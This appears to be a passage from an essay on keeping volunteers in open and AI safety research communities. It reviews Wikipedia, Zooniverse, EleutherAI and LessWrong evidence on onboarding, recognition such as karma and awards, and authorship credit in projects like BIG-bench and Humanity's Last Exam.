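The effect may also be a fluke. The researchers planned six comparisons, using two levels of activity over three periods. Two were statistically significant at the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.031, and three more came close. But if an invitation did nothing, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. Neither result passes a common but rather strict correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0083. The researchers argue that a fluke is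 unlikely because the results all point the same way. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent tests, because all six tests used the same people, and a control group that happened to be slightly less keen would have pulled every result in the same direction.

*Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reports a Cornell University team's trial on French Wikipedia, which covered 57,084 new accounts. Some newcomers received a ready-made welcome message, and one version offered contact with a human mentor. Neither version had a significant effect on whether people edited within a week or on how much time they spent. The team had registered its plan in advance, so it could not have picked the most favorable comparison afterwards.

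The two trials may not conflict, however. The French trial included newly created accounts, while the Teahouse trial included only people who had made five edits in two days. An invitation to a help forum could help retain someone who is already editing but have no effect on someone who registered out of curiosity.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has tested a more ambitious kind of help called the Newcomer Homepage. It suggests articles that need work, sorted by difficulty into easy, medium and hard tasks and matched to topics the newcomer chooses. It also assigns each newcomer a mentor, an experienced editor who has volunteered to answer questions. Warncke-Wang and colleagues tested the homepage in a randomised experiment on 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English. Newcomers invited to use the homepage had about 1% higher odds of making an edit in their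 first 24 hours. Retention did not change, nor did the number of edits people made in their first 15 days.

Bayer (2024), in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, considers the researchers' phrase "modest gains" a bit generous. An earlier experiment on four Wikipedias had found that the homepage improved retention, but a larger one did not. The homepage seemed to distract newcomers who arrived with an edit in mind, though it helped those who registered without one. A maintainer who sends every newcomer to a list of good first issues could similarly distract someone who came to fix a particular bug.

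Other attempts fared no better. Newcomers enjoyed the Wikipedia Adventure, a game-like tutorial, but Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports that in a randomised trial it did not change how much they took part afterwards. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, began to label posts by new users in the hope that others would treat them more gently. According to *Can badges foster a more welcoming culture on Q&A boards?*, which estimates the effect without a randomised trial, the label did not counter the decline in retention. These results are discouraging for communities that plan to keep volunteers by improving their welcome page. Thanks and awards from other people, which belong under the topic of recognition, have done rather better.

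Longer and more structured introductions look more promising, although the evidence for them is weaker. Students in the Wikipedia Education Program learn the site's rules and make simple corrections before moving on to harder work. Warncke-Wang and colleagues cite research in which these students contributed better edits and stayed longer than similar newcomers. However, the students were not randomly assigned, and people who edit for a course differ from people who join on their own. The same review covers OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, where group mapping parties helped less skilled contributors but kept very few of them. Among groups mapping areas in need of humanitarian aid, those with an organised path into longer-term work kept more people.

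### Reminders and well-timed messages

Zooniverse has had some success emailing volunteers who have stopped contributing. Segal, Simpson and colleagues looked at 16 projects and found that between 56% and 87% of volunteers had been active for less than a day. In August and September 2014, they ran a trial with people who had left after less than a day and others who had left after one to ten days. They emailed 306 people in the first group a week after their last login and 541 in the second group two weeks after theirs, and they sent no email to a randomly chosen control group.

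The email thanked volunteers, pointed them to the project's discussion page, explained that the scientists combine many people's answers so an occasional error does no harm, and suggested other projects in case this one did not suit them. It briefly addressed the three main complaints from the survey. People who got the email were significantly more likely to return than people who did not. Those who returned after an email also worked at least as fast, and stayed at least as long, as those who returned without one.

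There is good evidence that the emails brought more people back, because they went to people chosen at random. The comparison of how long people stayed is less reliable, since it covers only those who came back, and the emails affected who did. Still, any project could use the method. A maintainer of TransformerLens could write to everyone who merged one pull request and then went quiet, mention what has changed in that part of the code and suggest a next task. This would take an afternoon, and dabblers at least might welcome it.

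The timing of encouragement also seems to affect how much volunteers contribute. *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing* (Segal, Gal and colleagues, 2016) describes software that predicted in real time when people classifying galaxies on Galaxy Zoo were about to stop, and showed them a motivational message. A message about individual volunteers' helpfulness increased contributions when it appeared at the predicted moment but not at a random one. The effect grew as the software gathered more data about users.

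A follow-up paper, *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation* (Segal, Gal and colleagues), weighed the long-term benefit of a message against the risk of interrupting someone who was working happily. According to USC CAIS, a research centre at the University of Southern California, one message told volunteers that they were doing a wonderful job, another stressed that they belonged to the Galaxy Zoo community, and a third tried to calm their worries about mistakes. The new method for timing the messages outperformed the earlier one and raised the contributions of thousands of users.

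Both trials measured how much people contributed, not how many months they kept coming back. A volunteer can classify 20 more galaxies without becoming more likely to return the next year. The software also needs data from thousands of users, and no AI safety library has that many volunteers.

Galaxy Zoo did not tell its volunteers what the messages were for because, as its *Messaging Test* (2015) explains, knowing would have affected the results. When Galaxy Zoo (2018) announced the findings on its blog, a volunteer named Jean Tate welcomed them but asked why it had taken so long to tell the people involved, since the first paper seemed to date from 2016. The organisers have since published a procedure for future experiments. An AI safety community that wanted to run a trial would do better to announce it first, even if that affected the results, because many of its members spend their spare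 time worrying about systems that influence people without their knowledge and would object to being treated that way.

### The Summer of Open AI Research

The most direct evidence on retention in an open AI research community comes from the Summer of Open AI Research, a programme EleutherAI ran in August 2025. People with no research experience had kept joining EleutherAI's Discord server and offering to help, and the organisers had no good way to bring them in. The programme grew out of a conversation about this problem in the off-topic channel, and EleutherAI organised it at short notice with no budget.

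Researchers from EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the AI safety organisation Apart and elsewhere offered 12 projects. The organisers expected about 100 applications but received more than 500 in two weeks, and they accepted 142 people after what they call a somewhat chaotic review. Two projects did not continue past the first week. The other ten ran to the end, when 99 participants were still active.

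The programme retained 70% of its participants, which the organisers called surprisingly decent. Much of the loss may have come from two projects stopping rather than from individuals losing interest. The average project had about 12 participants, so if those two were of average size and none of their members moved to another team, they account for about 24 of the 43 people who left. The other ten projects would then have kept about 84% of their participants. This is a rough estimate, because EleutherAI has not said how large the two projects were, but it suggests that a programme could improve retention considerably by checking beforehand that each project is likely to last beyond its first week.

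Some participants carried on for several months after the programme ended. At least four papers reached conference workshops, and most of the participants who worked on them had not published before. Only one of the four, on steering a language model away from making things up, is close to safety research. The others are about piano music, audio compression and how well models that process images understand space. The programme is therefore direct evidence about the kind of community in which AI safety volunteers often start, but weaker evidence about people who volunteer because they are worried about AI.

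The gap between EleutherAI's 70% retention and the 27% of Zooniverse participants who came back for a second day does not show that mentoring works. EleutherAI chose 142 people from more than 500 applicants, whereas Zooniverse counts everyone who took part. If EleutherAI had accepted all the applicants and the same 99 had stayed, its retention would have been at most 20%.

The length of the programme matters as well. Most people, particularly students, can find time for a few weeks in August, and an end date, which library maintenance lacks, makes it easier to keep going when the work turns dull. A volunteer who planned to stay for one month and did so counts as a short stay in the invented example above, but as a complete success in a summer programme. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of the 142 were still contributing to some open project a year later, and how many of the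 rejected applicants were.

EleutherAI could better measure the programme's effect on later volunteering without much extra work. If it again has several times as many suitable applicants as places, it could fill the last few dozen places by lottery, then follow everyone in the lottery for a year. Those who got a place and those who didn't would be similar on average, so a clear difference in later volunteering would probably be due to the programme.

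EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) describes the programme's second edition, which runs online for five weeks and includes projects on interpretability, AI safety, astronomy and other subjects. Some projects ask for as little as 6 hours a week, others for 20 to 30. Most call for Python experience, and organisers judge applicants by their ability to contribute. The organisers expected to keep a smaller share of participants than in 2025, but gave no reason. They do not seem to have published any results yet. When they do, it will be worth comparing completion rates for projects that asked for 25 hours a week with those that asked for 6.

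### What AI Safety Camp's participants did next

AI Safety Camp has been bringing newcomers into the field since 2018. It is online and part-time, which suits people who cannot take a full-time fellowship. Anyone can apply to lead a project. The organisers require a written plan, then help the lead find a team. The leads are often not well-known researchers, but they have to work on the project themselves.

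The camp's organisers judge it mainly by what people do afterwards. They commissioned an evaluation from the research consultancy Arb, which asked former participants what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. Many had liked it and gone on to work in AI safety. One participant from the 2022 camp said two years later that the research begun there was continuing at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and that four of the six people on its interpretability team had attended a camp. The organisers also list about 50 pieces of research from past camps, most of them forum posts rather than papers.

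The four-out-of-six figure leaves out everyone who attended a camp and did not go into research, just as a survey of current volunteers leaves out those who quit. Much of the praise also appeared while the camp was short of money and its supporters were defending it. At least one participant regretted joining and told the organisers that the time would have been better spent learning something else.

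Nobody knows how many of the successful participants would have ended up in AI safety anyway. One of the organisers is unsure and asked the evaluators to question the most successful alumni about it. These alumni are probably not the best people to ask, since someone who enjoyed a camp and then got a good job will naturally credit the camp. Rejected applicants would be more informative.

The camp's own retention is close to zero by the usual definition, because most of its projects end and their teams disband. But the best outcome its organisers could hope for is that someone spends a few months on a camp project and then ten years in AI safety research.

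## Recognition: karma, thanks and awards

A maintainer can thank a volunteer in less than a minute, so thanks would be an easy way to keep people contributing if it worked. In two experiments on Wikipedia, awards that cost nothing kept at least some editors contributing.

Recognition is appreciation that people show inside a community, such as thanks, votes or awards. Credit is a public record of who did what, such as authorship, and it counts with employers and universities outside the community. Feedback is information about what is right or wrong with the work, and a reviewer can give it without showing appreciation. For example, a maintainer gives feedback by writing that a test fails on long inputs. Thanking the volunteer who fixes the test is recognition, but it teaches the volunteer nothing new about the code.

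Someone who upvotes a forum post may mean that the argument is sound, that the author deserves thanks, or that more people should read it, and the author can't tell which from the score.

### Votes on LessWrong

LessWrong is a discussion site whose users write about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Its team also runs the Alignment Forum, and the two sites share software and a database. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma is the total number of points they have received from other people's votes. One click gives a normal vote, and holding the button down gives a strong vote. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, the number of points a vote is worth depends on the voter's own karma.

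| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If ten newcomers each upvote a comment with a single click, it gains ten points, and one strong downvote from a reader with 25,000 karma cancels all ten. One user notes that authors also strong-upvote their own posts by default, so that reader's post would start with ten points and a newcomer's with one.

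The voting system depends on users using strong votes sparingly. One user who checked six weeks of their voting history had strong-upvoted between 5 and 25% of posts and hardly any comments, but often used strong votes during disputes about community norms. Another user recalled that the team weighted votes partly to stop large influxes of new users from overwhelming the site and its culture.

### Who may post on the Alignment Forum

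The Alignment Forum is much more selective. In 2021 it had about 50 to 100 members who could post without review, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Everybody else can submit a post for review or publish it on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator may promote it to the Alignment Forum. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed to the forum, so evidently non-members had contributed too. Anything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where any user can comment on it. Only members' votes count toward the Alignment Forum's separate karma scores, according to its *Welcome and FAQ*.

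The Alignment Forum's operators usually offer membership only after several members are excited to see a person's work. Working professionally on alignment is not enough. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator described reading through people's comments to judge whether they were reliably good enough to promote, but admitted it was hard to say what made a comment good.

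*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes the process of becoming a member as long and opaque. Its author had worked from August 2020 to the following April on a post summarizing 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. The post appeared on the forum, but the author was not a member and could not answer comments on it there. An operator replied that the team treated applications as information for its own decisions and almost never invited anyone without a long record of good alignment work. The operator explained that every member can promote other people's posts, so membership amounts to a job as a curator.

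The forum's rules now let authors join the discussion of their own promoted posts, which deals with the oddest part of the complaint. The standard for membership is still vague, so a volunteer can spend a year writing for the forum without knowing how close they are to meeting it.

### New users and AI-written posts

Other users can vote on a newcomer's first post only if a moderator approves it. In 2026 LessWrong changed its rules for both newcomers and established authors on text written with large language models. Under the old guideline, authors who used AI were supposed to spend at least one minute per 50 words checking and editing the text, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators enforced this fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against everyone else.

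Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a block labelled with the model's name. Light editing, research help and code are exempt. Software estimates the probability that a model wrote the rest and automatically rejects posts above a threshold, which the moderators said they would lower. Established authors now go through the same check. New users still face a higher bar, and moderators will probably not approve a first post that consists mostly of AI blocks.

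The moderators mainly argue that readers treat a post as testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim may awkwardly discover that a model added it and that they don't believe it. One moderator worried more that people implicitly vouch that a sentence is worth reading when they publish it, and AI has made this much easier to do.

Neel Nanda objected that readers would take a label as a sign to ignore the post. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it in his own style, and edits the result. The moderators answered that four of his posts had scored 0.0 on the detector and needed no label. He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by every word. A moderator replied that many people, including some with high karma, misjudge whether they do.

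The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site that runs on the same software, tried having users declare their AI use, but some disclosed use that did not matter and others hid use that did. In July 2026 the forum announced a trial of automatic labels based on an AI detector's score (EA Forum, 2026).

These rules protect the value of recognition, because a vote means little on a post that no person wrote. They also make posting for the first time more daunting. In *A letter to the editor*, a newcomer describes reading rejected posts on LessWrong to learn what to avoid, and being surprised at how many the moderators had turned down as AI-written or probably so. A mistaken rejection probably discourages a newcomer more than a veteran, who has earlier posts to point to.

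### The annual review

Each winter, LessWrong users review posts from the previous year. In *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), RobertM gives the reasoning of a member of the site's team who is fairly sceptical of the review. Experiments rarely settle the questions people discuss on LessWrong, so the community needs some way to check whether the posts that excited it still make sense after the excitement fades.

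The review has three phases. For two weeks users nominate posts by voting for them, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. Users then have four weeks to write reviews, and posts with at least one review go to a final vote. Stronger votes use disproportionately more points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter with 500 points can give a strength of 9 to only eleven posts.

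The following figures cover posts on all subjects and come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and RobertM's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026).

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Chosen for Best of LessWrong | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

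About 1% of LessWrong posts from 2024 received the site's highest recognition. The team asks reviewers for concrete evidence of use, for example that they sent a post to seven people and it helped them understand something. This favours work that other people build on, which is closer to what AI safety needs than a high score in the first week. LessWrong does not seem to publish equivalent figures for people, such as how many first-time authors write a second post.

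The review is not independent of karma, however, because the team multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. The users whose votes count most in everyday voting therefore also count most in the review. One user complained that only very active readers know enough posts to spend 500 points. Another pointed out that even a critical first review sends a bad post to the final vote, so a critic should logically keep quiet until somebody praises it.

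A third user wanted a separate contest for popular posts that turned out to be wrong. Someone in the same discussion replied that anyone can find those by comparing the most upvoted posts with the review's results. The site also shows a critical review beside a winning post if the review has at least 10 karma. The team still wanted more criticism, so it lengthened the discussion phase for the 2024 posts, as *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* explains.

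### Random awards on Wikipedia

The best evidence that recognition affects volunteers comes from two experiments in which researchers gave awards at random. Nobody has run a controlled trial of karma on either forum.

Wikipedia editors can thank each other with a barnstar, a small picture that one editor posts publicly on another's page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, took the top 1% of 144,120 active English Wikipedia editors by number of edits, then excluded administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar. They drew 200 of the rest at random, gave 100 of them a barnstar and tracked all 200 for 90 days.

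The award increased median productivity by 60% relative to the control group. By day 90 the median recipient's total was 2.94 times the number of edits made in the 30 days before the experiment, against 2.21 times for the control group. The 60% figure makes sense if both totals include those 30 days, which leaves 1.94 and 1.21 for the experiment itself. On that measure, editors who kept up their old pace for 90 days would have scored 3. Both groups slowed down, as people chosen for being unusually busy generally do, but the recipients slowed down less. Five recipients stopped editing altogether, compared with 14 in the control group.

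Twelve recipients also got at least one further barnstar from other editors, compared with two people in the control group, although the twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients. Restivo and van de Rijt conclude that the first award raised people's standing rather than the quality of their work. With only twelve people, they could easily have missed a modest difference in productivity, but the gap between twelve and two is hard to explain without a rise in standing.

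All 200 editors in the study were among Wikipedia's most dedicated. In a follow-up, *No praise without effort* (2014), Restivo and van de Rijt warned that rewards might be counterproductive for people not yet well embedded in the community. If so, rewards would be a poor way to retain newcomers.

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, ran an experiment with newcomers to German-language Wikipedia. Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus identified people who had just made their first edits to articles. A program kept those who had contributed at least twice, with at least five days between their first and last edits, and a manual check removed vandals and advertisers. About 370 people remained each month, and 150 of them, chosen at random, received an award called the Edelweiss with Star. Each recipient got a notice on their talk page, and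 their pseudonym was added to a public list that respected Swiss editors had agreed to support.

In the following month, 42% of the 1,617 recipients were active, compared with 35% of the 2,390 people in the control group, or one extra active newcomer for every 14 awards. Some of this activity was thank-you notes and edits to recipients' own pages. Excluding it, the difference was five points, or one newcomer for every 20 awards. The difference lasted for a year, but by the fourth quarter it had shrunk to three points (26% against 23%), and in the fifth it was no longer statistically significant.

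Recipients also did more of the dull work. About 19% joined discussions on talk pages in the first month, compared with 13% of the control group. One recipient wrote that they had meant to make only occasional corrections but were now working on a first article.

This is a better result than most attempts to welcome newcomers have had, including the ready-made messages on French Wikipedia, though Gallus's newcomers had already come back at least once. Gallus was also cautious about her finding because it was surprising and came from a single study. She calculated that someone who had thought there was a 5% chance that such awards work should now put it at only about 51%, and someone who had started at 20% should put it at 83%. The barnstar experiment is a reason to start nearer 20% than 5%.

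Awards also lose their value when everybody has one. Gallus recommends using them sparingly, which suits a small project. A TransformerLens maintainer could thank three people a month by name for specific repairs. That would be honest, whereas Gallus did not disclose on the award page that recipients were picked at random.

### GitHub's streak counters

GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, used to show on every developer's profile their current and longest runs of consecutive days with a contribution. In May 2016 it removed both without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) compared the behaviour of 433,138 developers before and after the change.

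Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those from early 2017. The counters had also influenced how much people contributed each day during a streak. In the year before the change, developers on streaks of 60 days or more made exactly one contribution on 36% of days, and on more than 40% of days towards the end of a streak. After the change, the overall figure fell to 32%. Moldon and colleagues suspect that many of these single contributions were made only to keep the streak alive and were not very productive.

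Developers also took slightly more time off. The share of work done at weekends fell by about a third of a percentage point among people with streaks of 20 days or more, and by less than a tenth of a point among developers in general. These changes are small, but no earlier week in 2016 had as large a drop as the week the counters disappeared.

This was not a randomised experiment, and the comparison between 2016 and 2017 also reflects anything else that changed on GitHub in that year. It is still good evidence that a visible number can make people work to increase it. Some developers kept going without the number. Many who had signed up for a challenge to code for 100 days in a row still reached day 100 after the change, then promptly stopped.

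A safety project that published a leaderboard of pull requests could expect something similar. Maintainers would have to review many one-line corrections to the documentation, and probably fewer volunteers would work on evaluations that take a month to get right.

### The case against visible scores

Forum karma counts approval instead of days, but it has a related problem in that it rewards work that is easy to like. A reader can tell within minutes whether an essay is clear and agreeable. Checking a proof or rerunning an interpretability experiment may take days, so most people who vote on one will not have checked it. LessWrong's annual review addresses this problem well for the few hundred posts a year that are nominated. Of the posts from 2024, 86% were not nominated, so they were judged only by their first votes.

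Scores may also concentrate attention on people who already have it. In *Revisiting the karma system*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people with the most karma tend to be the most committed members and the most likely to share the community's views, so giving them stronger votes adds to groupthink. The barnstar experiment partly supports this argument, because recognition attracted more recognition. In the review, Joe Carlsmith wrote the winning post of 2024 and five others in the top 50, which could equally reflect his reputation or the quality of the posts.

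Established users defend weighted votes on practical grounds. In an Effective Altruism Forum poll, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant credited the weights with keeping moderation sustainable, and usually agreed with other users' decisions to vote a post below zero. Another liked the principle but thought the gap was too wide when a veteran's strong vote was worth 8 points and a newcomer's was worth 2. That objection seems right. Weighted votes can protect a forum from a large influx of strangers, but a ratio smaller than ten to one would probably be enough, and would leave newcomers some influence over which of them the community notices.

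The newcomer whose first post gets no response is the most worrying case for a community that depends on volunteers. Gallus's control group resembles these newcomers in having done reasonable work and received no award, but its members did not know the award existed. Gallus chose this deliberately, and did not randomise the higher levels of the award because people who had tried for one and missed it might lose heart. On a forum, everyone can see that a first post has 1 point while the post above it has 150, and the newcomer may take the low score as a judgement when in fact few people opened the page.

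Votes can also mislead when nobody means any harm. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a user described upvoting or downvoting each comment to bring it to the total it seemed to deserve. Under the system LessWrong was introducing, that habit could result in one new user gaining nine points and another losing at least seven for an equally good comment.

### What the experiments leave out about research

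The experiments measured small, frequent actions. Restivo and van de Rijt counted edits, Gallus recorded whether newcomers made any, and Moldon and colleagues tracked daily contributions. None measured quality. Gallus chose not to compare edit counts, because one person may write a whole article and save it once while another saves every corrected comma.

A volunteer alignment researcher may spend three months working out how a small model does arithmetic, with nothing to show until the end, and then publish a post that perhaps ten people can judge. Recognition on a forum comes only after publication, so it cannot help in the second month, when the volunteer is stuck and wondering whether to go on. EleutherAI's open project channels probably did more for people at that stage, because others could read along and show interest before the work was finished.

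Motives may differ too. German Wikipedia's newcomers worked under pseudonyms, so career benefits cannot explain the edelweiss award's effect on them. Some alignment volunteers hope for a job in the field, and a high karma score or membership of the Alignment Forum may impress an employer. Recognition could therefore affect them more strongly than it did the Wikipedia editors, including by changing what they choose to work on.

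LessWrong could test this by having experienced users write thoughtful comments on a random half of the first posts that pass moderation, then counting how many authors in each group post again within six months. The test would need roughly 750 authors per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as Gallus's first-month result. A site with nearly 5,000 posts a year might find that many first-time authors within a few years, but an interpretability library with a few dozen volunteers is too small for this test.

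## Credit: authorship and attribution

A volunteer can mention a high karma score in a job application, but only an employer who reads LessWrong will know what it means. Most employers and universities recognize authorship of a published paper, so volunteers can still use that credit after they leave the community where they earned it.

Two of EleutherAI's early volunteers earned a good deal of authorship credit. Eric Hallahan is third of 17 authors on the paper about GPT-NeoX-20B, the group's largest model, and Laurence Golding is fourth of 12 on the Pile paper. Phang and colleagues cite both papers, which anyone deciding whether to hire or admit either volunteer can look up.

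It is less clear how strongly credit motivates people to keep contributing. Few respondents to the open-source survey by Gerosa and colleagues named reputation or their careers as a reason to continue. Volunteers who hope for research jobs probably care more about credit, because employers in research look closely at publications, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

### How projects record who did what

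Author lists are easy to understand but not very informative. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has usually supervised it, but a reader cannot tell what the authors in between did.

The Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, supplies some of that information by sorting research work into 14 roles. *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), from NISO, the US standards body for libraries and publishers, defines each role. "Software" includes programming and testing existing code, while "validation" means checking that results can be reproduced. If a volunteer team published an evaluation, the person who wrote the code would get the first role and the person who reran it to check the scores would get the second. According to LaLIST's *Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) Formalized as ANSI/NISO Standard* (2022), more than 50 organisations, mostly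 publishers, already used the taxonomy.

Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, until recently could record only one role for each contributor. Crossref's *Schema 5.5 now available* announces a 2026 update that lets publishers record several roles, using the CRediT terms. The update also adds a record type for blogs, which could help communities that publish much of their work as posts.

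Code projects get an automatic record of contributions from their commit history, the log of saved changes and who made them. Young, Trujillo and colleagues (2021), in *Which contributions count?*, describe its flaws. GitHub's contributor page shows at most 100 people, ranked by number of commits, and some of them are bots. Merging code can erase or alter commits, and people sometimes commit code that someone else wrote. People who only answer questions or raise money do not appear.

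Some projects therefore keep a list of contributors by hand. All Contributors is a standard format for such lists, with 32 types of contribution, including mentoring, translation and code review. Young and colleagues compared the lists of 2,855 projects with GitHub's own records. The lists named some people missing from GitHub's records, such as those who had suggested ideas or tested the software. But more than 90% of the projects listed fewer people than appeared in GitHub's log of everyone who had interacted with the project. In most projects, everyone on the list had contributed code, and some people who had contributed code were missing.

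Young and colleagues suggest that projects may reserve the list for substantial contributions, or that adding people by hand is a chore. These projects all chose to use All Contributors, so they were probably more careful about credit than most. Lists kept by hand can credit any kind of work, but in practice most of the people on them write code.

Test collections have a similar difficulty. *CSPLib* (2019) reviews twenty years of a shared problem library for constraint programming, a branch of computer science. Many people used the problems but few submitted any, partly because submitting earned little credit. The maintainers now give each problem a ready-made citation that names the person who proposed it, and an evaluation suite could easily do the same. *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics* (2024) similarly recommends bundling a standard citation file with a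 benchmark. It also argues that people contribute when the results interest them and contributing is easy, so citations alone would probably not attract enough contributions to a suite.

### BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam

Two large collaborations offered authorship as the reward for contributing test material. One was BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for language models that grew out of the *Workshop on Enormous Language Models* at the 2021 machine learning conference ICLR. The workshop invited participants to submit tasks instead of research papers. Teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the tasks on their best models, so people without much computing power could take part. Contributors of accepted tasks became authors of the resulting paper.

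The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the training-data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam to test models on expert academic knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they offered authorship to everyone with an accepted question. They also offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first had to find a question that leading models got wrong. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

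The BIG-bench counts in the table come from Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) and describe the project at its release. The organisers planned to keep accepting tasks.

| | BIG-bench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| What earned authorship | An accepted task | An accepted question |
| Material | 204 tasks | 2,500 public questions and a private set |
| People | 444 authors | Nearly 1,000 contributors |
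| Institutions | 132 | More than 500 |
| Order of names | Alphabetical by first name | By number of accepted questions |

The prizes in Humanity's Last Exam could go to at most 550 people, so at least 400 or so contributors received authorship but no money. After the first release, the organisers reopened submissions and received thousands more. The author list names nearly 300 late contributors. If the prize money had already gone by then, as seems likely, authorship was enough to attract them.

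BIG-bench gives everyone the same credit, whether they wrote one small task or several large ones. *With Registered Reports Towards Large Scale Data Curation* (2020), which proposes offering authorship for labelling data, warns that if a fixed amount of work earns authorship, people may reasonably do only that amount. It suggests ranking authors by how much they did, as Humanity's Last Exam does.

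Ranking contributors by their number of accepted questions ignores quality, so someone with ten hasty questions can rank above someone with three careful ones. The journal version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. After two audits, the organisers estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. They treated submissions from people with low acceptance rates as a warning sign and revised or removed some questions, but anyone with a question accepted in any version of the dataset could still be an author.

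The first version of the paper names organisers, question writers and auditors under separate headings. It has no heading for the experts who wrote one to three reviews of each of the 13,000 questions. Some may appear under other headings, but a reader cannot identify them.

### What one name among hundreds is worth

When *Nature* published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2026, the byline listed the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, and the individual names moved to the end of the paper. A standard citation therefore names no individual contributor. Researchers usually cite BIG-bench as "Srivastava and colleagues" because its author list is alphabetical by first name and Aarohi Srivastava comes first. Few readers of either citation will see an ordinary contributor's name.

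Employers have taken more notice. ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, included the *Nature* paper in its own research series because its head of health AI research, Shadab Khan, was in the consortium, where he is listed among the late contributors. In Germany, the Leibniz institute IPN added an employee's name to the three bodies in its publication record, and the University of Halle's repository lists the paper under Mikhail Kalinin (2026) "and many others". Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* highlighted Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University, who ranks second among the question writers.

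Those people already had jobs, and their institutions gained a *Nature* paper. The benefit is less certain for somebody trying to enter AI safety. An employer who knows the project can infer that the applicant wrote at least one question that the models failed to answer and the reviewers approved. Roughly one in five of the 13,000 reviewed questions reached the public set, so this is evidence of subject expertise, but only weak evidence that the applicant can plan or finish a study. A student with no other publications should still accept the credit, but a small project such as those in EleutherAI's summer programme would probably give the student more to discuss in an interview.

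Credit can also be less useful when the work must stay secret. The late contributors' questions went into a private set that the organisers are keeping for future evaluations, so a contributor who showed one to a prospective employer would risk spoiling the test. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark that paid its contributors, had stricter rules, under which they signed over all rights to accepted problems and could not republish them. Volunteers who write safety evaluations face the same difficulty whenever a suite has to keep its questions out of training data.

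Some people credited as authors on *Humanity's Last Exam* did not know that it would be published in *Nature*. In *Humanity's Last Exam has been Published on Nature. An Unexpected Consortium Authorship*, a contributor of two accepted questions on transport engineering recalls not knowing that the organisers planned a paper. Authorship therefore cannot have been this contributor's motive, although the organisers had advertised it. In *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, on Economist Writing Every Day, an economist was also surprised by the journal version and noted that another project was keeping all of its hundreds of co-authors informed.

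The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, expects authors to approve the final version of a paper and answer for the work. People who learn only after publication that they were listed as authors cannot have approved it and may not want to answer for it. Using a mailing list to contact them beforehand would have solved most of the problem.

### Ideas taken from open channels

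A volunteer whose idea appears in someone else's paper gets no credit from any of these systems. EleutherAI ran this risk by planning its research in public. Phang and colleagues were particularly worried about company laboratories and well-funded academic groups, which could carry out an idea faster than volunteers.

To help secure credit for their work, Phang and colleagues cited their own tweets in papers, including a 2021 tweet by Stella Biderman about rotary embeddings, which tell a language model the order of the words it is processing. They also documented findings on EleutherAI's blog that they did not write up formally. A dated tweet or post can show who had an idea first, but only if later researchers find and cite it. Phang and colleagues conceded that these steps were not always enough, but kept the channels open.

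That was a reasonable decision for EleutherAI, which gained discussion and new members, but a volunteer whose idea somebody took lost a possible paper. Phang and colleagues had other publications, whereas a newcomer with one good idea has much more to lose and may not realise this when typing it into a public channel. Phang and colleagues do not report how often people took others' ideas, so it is hard to say how much volunteers lost.

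Other open groups kept more of their work private. According to Phang and colleagues, BigScience used an invitation-only workspace, and LAION, a group that builds open datasets, did much of its research on a second, private server until the work was ready to show. Working in private makes ideas harder to take, but it prevents newcomers from reading along, which is how Hallahan started. Groups could compromise by keeping channels open by default and letting first-time authors move a project to a private one until they have a draft. They could also register their blog posts under Crossref's new record type to make them easier to cite.

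### Credit in proportion to contribution

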